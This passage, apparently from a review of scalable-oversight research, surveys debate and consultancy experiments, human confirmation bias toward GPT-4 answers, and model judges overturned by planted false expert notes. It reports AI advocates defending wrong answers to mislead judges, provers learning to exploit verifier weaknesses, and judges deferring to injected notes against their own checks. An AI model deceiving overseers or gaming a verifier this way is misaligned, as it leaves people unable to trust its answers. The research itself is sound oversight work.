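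Haiku had accepted 15% of Sonnet's honest mistakes, but this doesn't mean lies are easier to catch. Sonnet had to lie about every question, including easy ones where Haiku could probably recognise the right answer, while its honest mistakes were presumably on harder ones. Sonnet also had no chance to practise, unlike the trained provers that learned to exploit a particular verifier's weaknesses.

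### Consultancy and debate with a hidden text

Experiments with human judges began with a simple gap in knowledge, where the experts had read a text that the judge could not see. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story. The expert advocates could quote short passages from the story, and the software marked real quotations so that the judge could recognize them.

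The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single advocate argued for a randomly assigned answer that was wrong half the time. Most advocates were people, many from a university debating team, but some were copies of GPT-4. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design with AI advocates, choosing the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each argument.

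| Experiment | Advocates | Judges | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate had no advantage over consultancy with GPT-4 as the advocate, partly because GPT-4 was unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the right one. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Khan and colleagues found that making advocates more persuasive raised judges' accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy. These are old models, so current ones would probably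 mislead judges more often as consultants.

Judges also ended human debates sooner, after an average of 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for human consultancies. They gained about 0.09 bits of information per round from human debates and about 0.01 from consultancies. These figures are low partly because the measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Each extra round reduced the judge's score by 0.05 points, and judges in consultancies would have scored better by guessing at random at the start.

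In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancy, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. This is the problem of not knowing what to ask. In debate, however, Khan and colleagues found that judges who could ask questions were no more accurate than judges who only read a transcript. This may be because the opposing advocate had already raised what the judge needed to ask about.

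Human judges were also more likely to be right when they were confident. When Khan and colleagues kept only the verdicts on written debates that judges gave with at least 75% confidence, accuracy rose to 94%, with 65% of the questions remaining. They point out that their results depend on verified quotations, because without them a dishonest advocate could invent a different story.

### When nothing is hidden

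An AI that knows more than its user usually has an advantage beyond having read a document the user hasn't. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested model judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions where the judge saw everything the advocates saw. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every task. But on the tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate gave a weaker judge little or no advantage over answering the question alone.

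The size of the gap in ability between the judge and the AI probably also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Debate did best for a given gap, but every method became less successful as the overseen AI grew stronger.

In a larger study with people, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), 507 participants judged statements about ten scientific and technological developments that few of them were likely to know well. Claude Opus 4.5 played the advocates and had no documents that were hidden from the judges. In the main debate experiment, judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. In consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

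The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but 57.6% is a poor score on questions with only two options. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, which is too small to establish that they did better than guessing. The debate group also started well below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. According to the paper, the benefit carried over to related questions that the debate had not covered, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily be due to chance. Weighted voting among several human judges gave the best result, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

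Model judges benefited less consistently from debate. Reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

### Why a consultant who is wrong half the time is unusual

Most people ask an AI a question because they expect it to be right. They have no reason to expect this of a consultant whose answer is assigned at random, and this difference can have a large effect on the results.

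*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged factual claims about the disease. GPT-4o argued its side using reference sources. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy.

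Across the pooled consultancy sessions, judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant defended the right answer and 37% when it defended the wrong one. Always agreeing with the consultant would have made them right about 50% of the time. If an AI were right 95% of the time and people reacted to it in the same way, they would be right about 82% of the time, whereas someone who always agreed with the AI would be right 95% of the time.

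Michael and colleagues chose random assignment to represent a worst case, in which training has taught an AI to sound right to people who can't tell whether it is. Random assignment also provides many wrong answers to study. But a method that beats this kind of consultancy may still do worse than simply believing a good AI.

Kenton and colleagues tested *open consultancy*, which is closer to ordinary use because the AI chooses which answer to defend. The AI convinced the judge as easily when its answer was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at spotting wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

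The COVID-19 study also tested whether debate works on people who already have an opinion. People with mainstream beliefs were right 71.1% of the time after debate and 56.0% after consultancy. For sceptics, the figures were 69.0% and 64.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. About half of the judges who started with the right answer ended up wrong when the consultant argued against it.

Each session took about 11 minutes, so the 448 debates took about 82 hours to judge. The judges reached about 31 more correct verdicts than they would have by keeping their first impressions, or one extra correct verdict for every two and a half hours or more of judging.

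### Checking an AI that is usually right

People who work with an AI can outperform it without checking anything it says. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions, and a model gets 60% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the rest. Alone, the person scores 55%, counting lucky guesses. If they answer the questions they know and copy the model's answers to the rest, they score 76%. Their advantage over the model disappears once it knows everything they do.

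In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) argue that this strategy probably contributed to a well-known 2022 result by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatting with a model did better than both the model alone and people alone. On general-knowledge questions, conversations that ended in a right answer were shorter, averaging 4.5 messages from the person, against 5.6 for wrong answers. People did best when they sent no messages. Harder questions might cause both longer conversations and more mistakes, so this doesn't show that asking questions did harm. The pattern did not appear for questions about long stories, where people had no knowledge of their own to draw on.

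Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that participants probably couldn't answer alone. In the preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four questions after talking to GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and the people were right 69% of the time. People who also saw a short argument for each option scored 73%.

People had far more time in the main experiment. For each of 48 questions on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, 106 freelancers gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

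GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. The freelancers were right 74% of the time without the research questions and 73% with them. After about 16 hours of research each, they reached no more correct verdicts than they would have by always agreeing with GPT-4.

Their research also made them more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, though less so than in its right ones. Many participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. Finding nothing is evidence for an answer only to the extent that the search would have exposed a mistake. If a search has a one-in-ten chance of exposing a wrong answer, finding nothing should raise a person's confidence from 75% to only 77%. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought just 39% of the research questions it suggested were likely to lead a non-expert to the right answer.

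Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Their two interventions were simple, and neither was a full multi-round debate. But the researchers knew of no published test in which people did better with an oversight method than with a leading model that chose its own answer.

### Model judges that disregard their own checks

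A model judge that can run code and query databases can still be misled by what others tell it. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, had four models judge whether an AI had completed tasks such as repairing software or moving data. They then repeated each judgment with a false note added, which said that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. The note overturned up to 40% of the correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the set of tasks.

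In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been transferred correctly, then failed the work because of a note that some requirements were unmet. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about 10% of correct verdicts.

In 67% to 75% of their harmful reversals, the two Claude judges investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. They also deferred more often when they investigated for longer. This may be because difficult cases take longer, but it is a reason to doubt that telling a judge to investigate more thoroughly would solve the problem.

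For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a one-line warning not to trust earlier reviews cut harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but it also cut helpful ones from 30% to 12%. The earlier review always contradicted the judge's own verdict, so it was right whenever the judge had been wrong. About a third of the helpful reversals came from better investigation. Withholding earlier verdicts would prevent them from influencing the judge, but would also remove any real information they contain. In prover-verifier deliberation, the verifier has to see the prover's answer, which is itself a confident statement of what the verdict should be.

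### How reliable people are in each round

Nearly all these experiments measure the average accuracy of the final verdict over a set of questions. The theorems about passed checks require a lower limit on how reliably a person carries out each check, which none of these experiments measured.

The closest figure comes from Michael and colleagues' analysis of errors. Judges reached the wrong verdict in 24 of the 154 human debates, and in about nine of those 24 they had missed a clear argument from the honest side. Such errors occurred in about 2% of rounds. The true rate of missed arguments is probably higher, because this count excludes those that did not lead to a wrong verdict.

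If people made mistakes in 2% of their checks, they could still use the coin test with the two-coloured sheet, because five rounds would accept a true claim at least 90% of the time. For random checks of the conference schedule with 100 requirements, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim would be only about 0.2%. But following an argument about a story is very different from comparing two times, so the real error rate for schedules could be much lower or higher than 2%.

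Zhang and colleagues propose recording every round of a review, including the questions people ask, the evidence they receive, the checks they carry out and their reasons for stopping. Researchers could then tell whether a person rejected a true claim because the AI had left out the evidence or because the person had misread it. They could also measure how the rates of false acceptance and false rejection change as a review gets longer.
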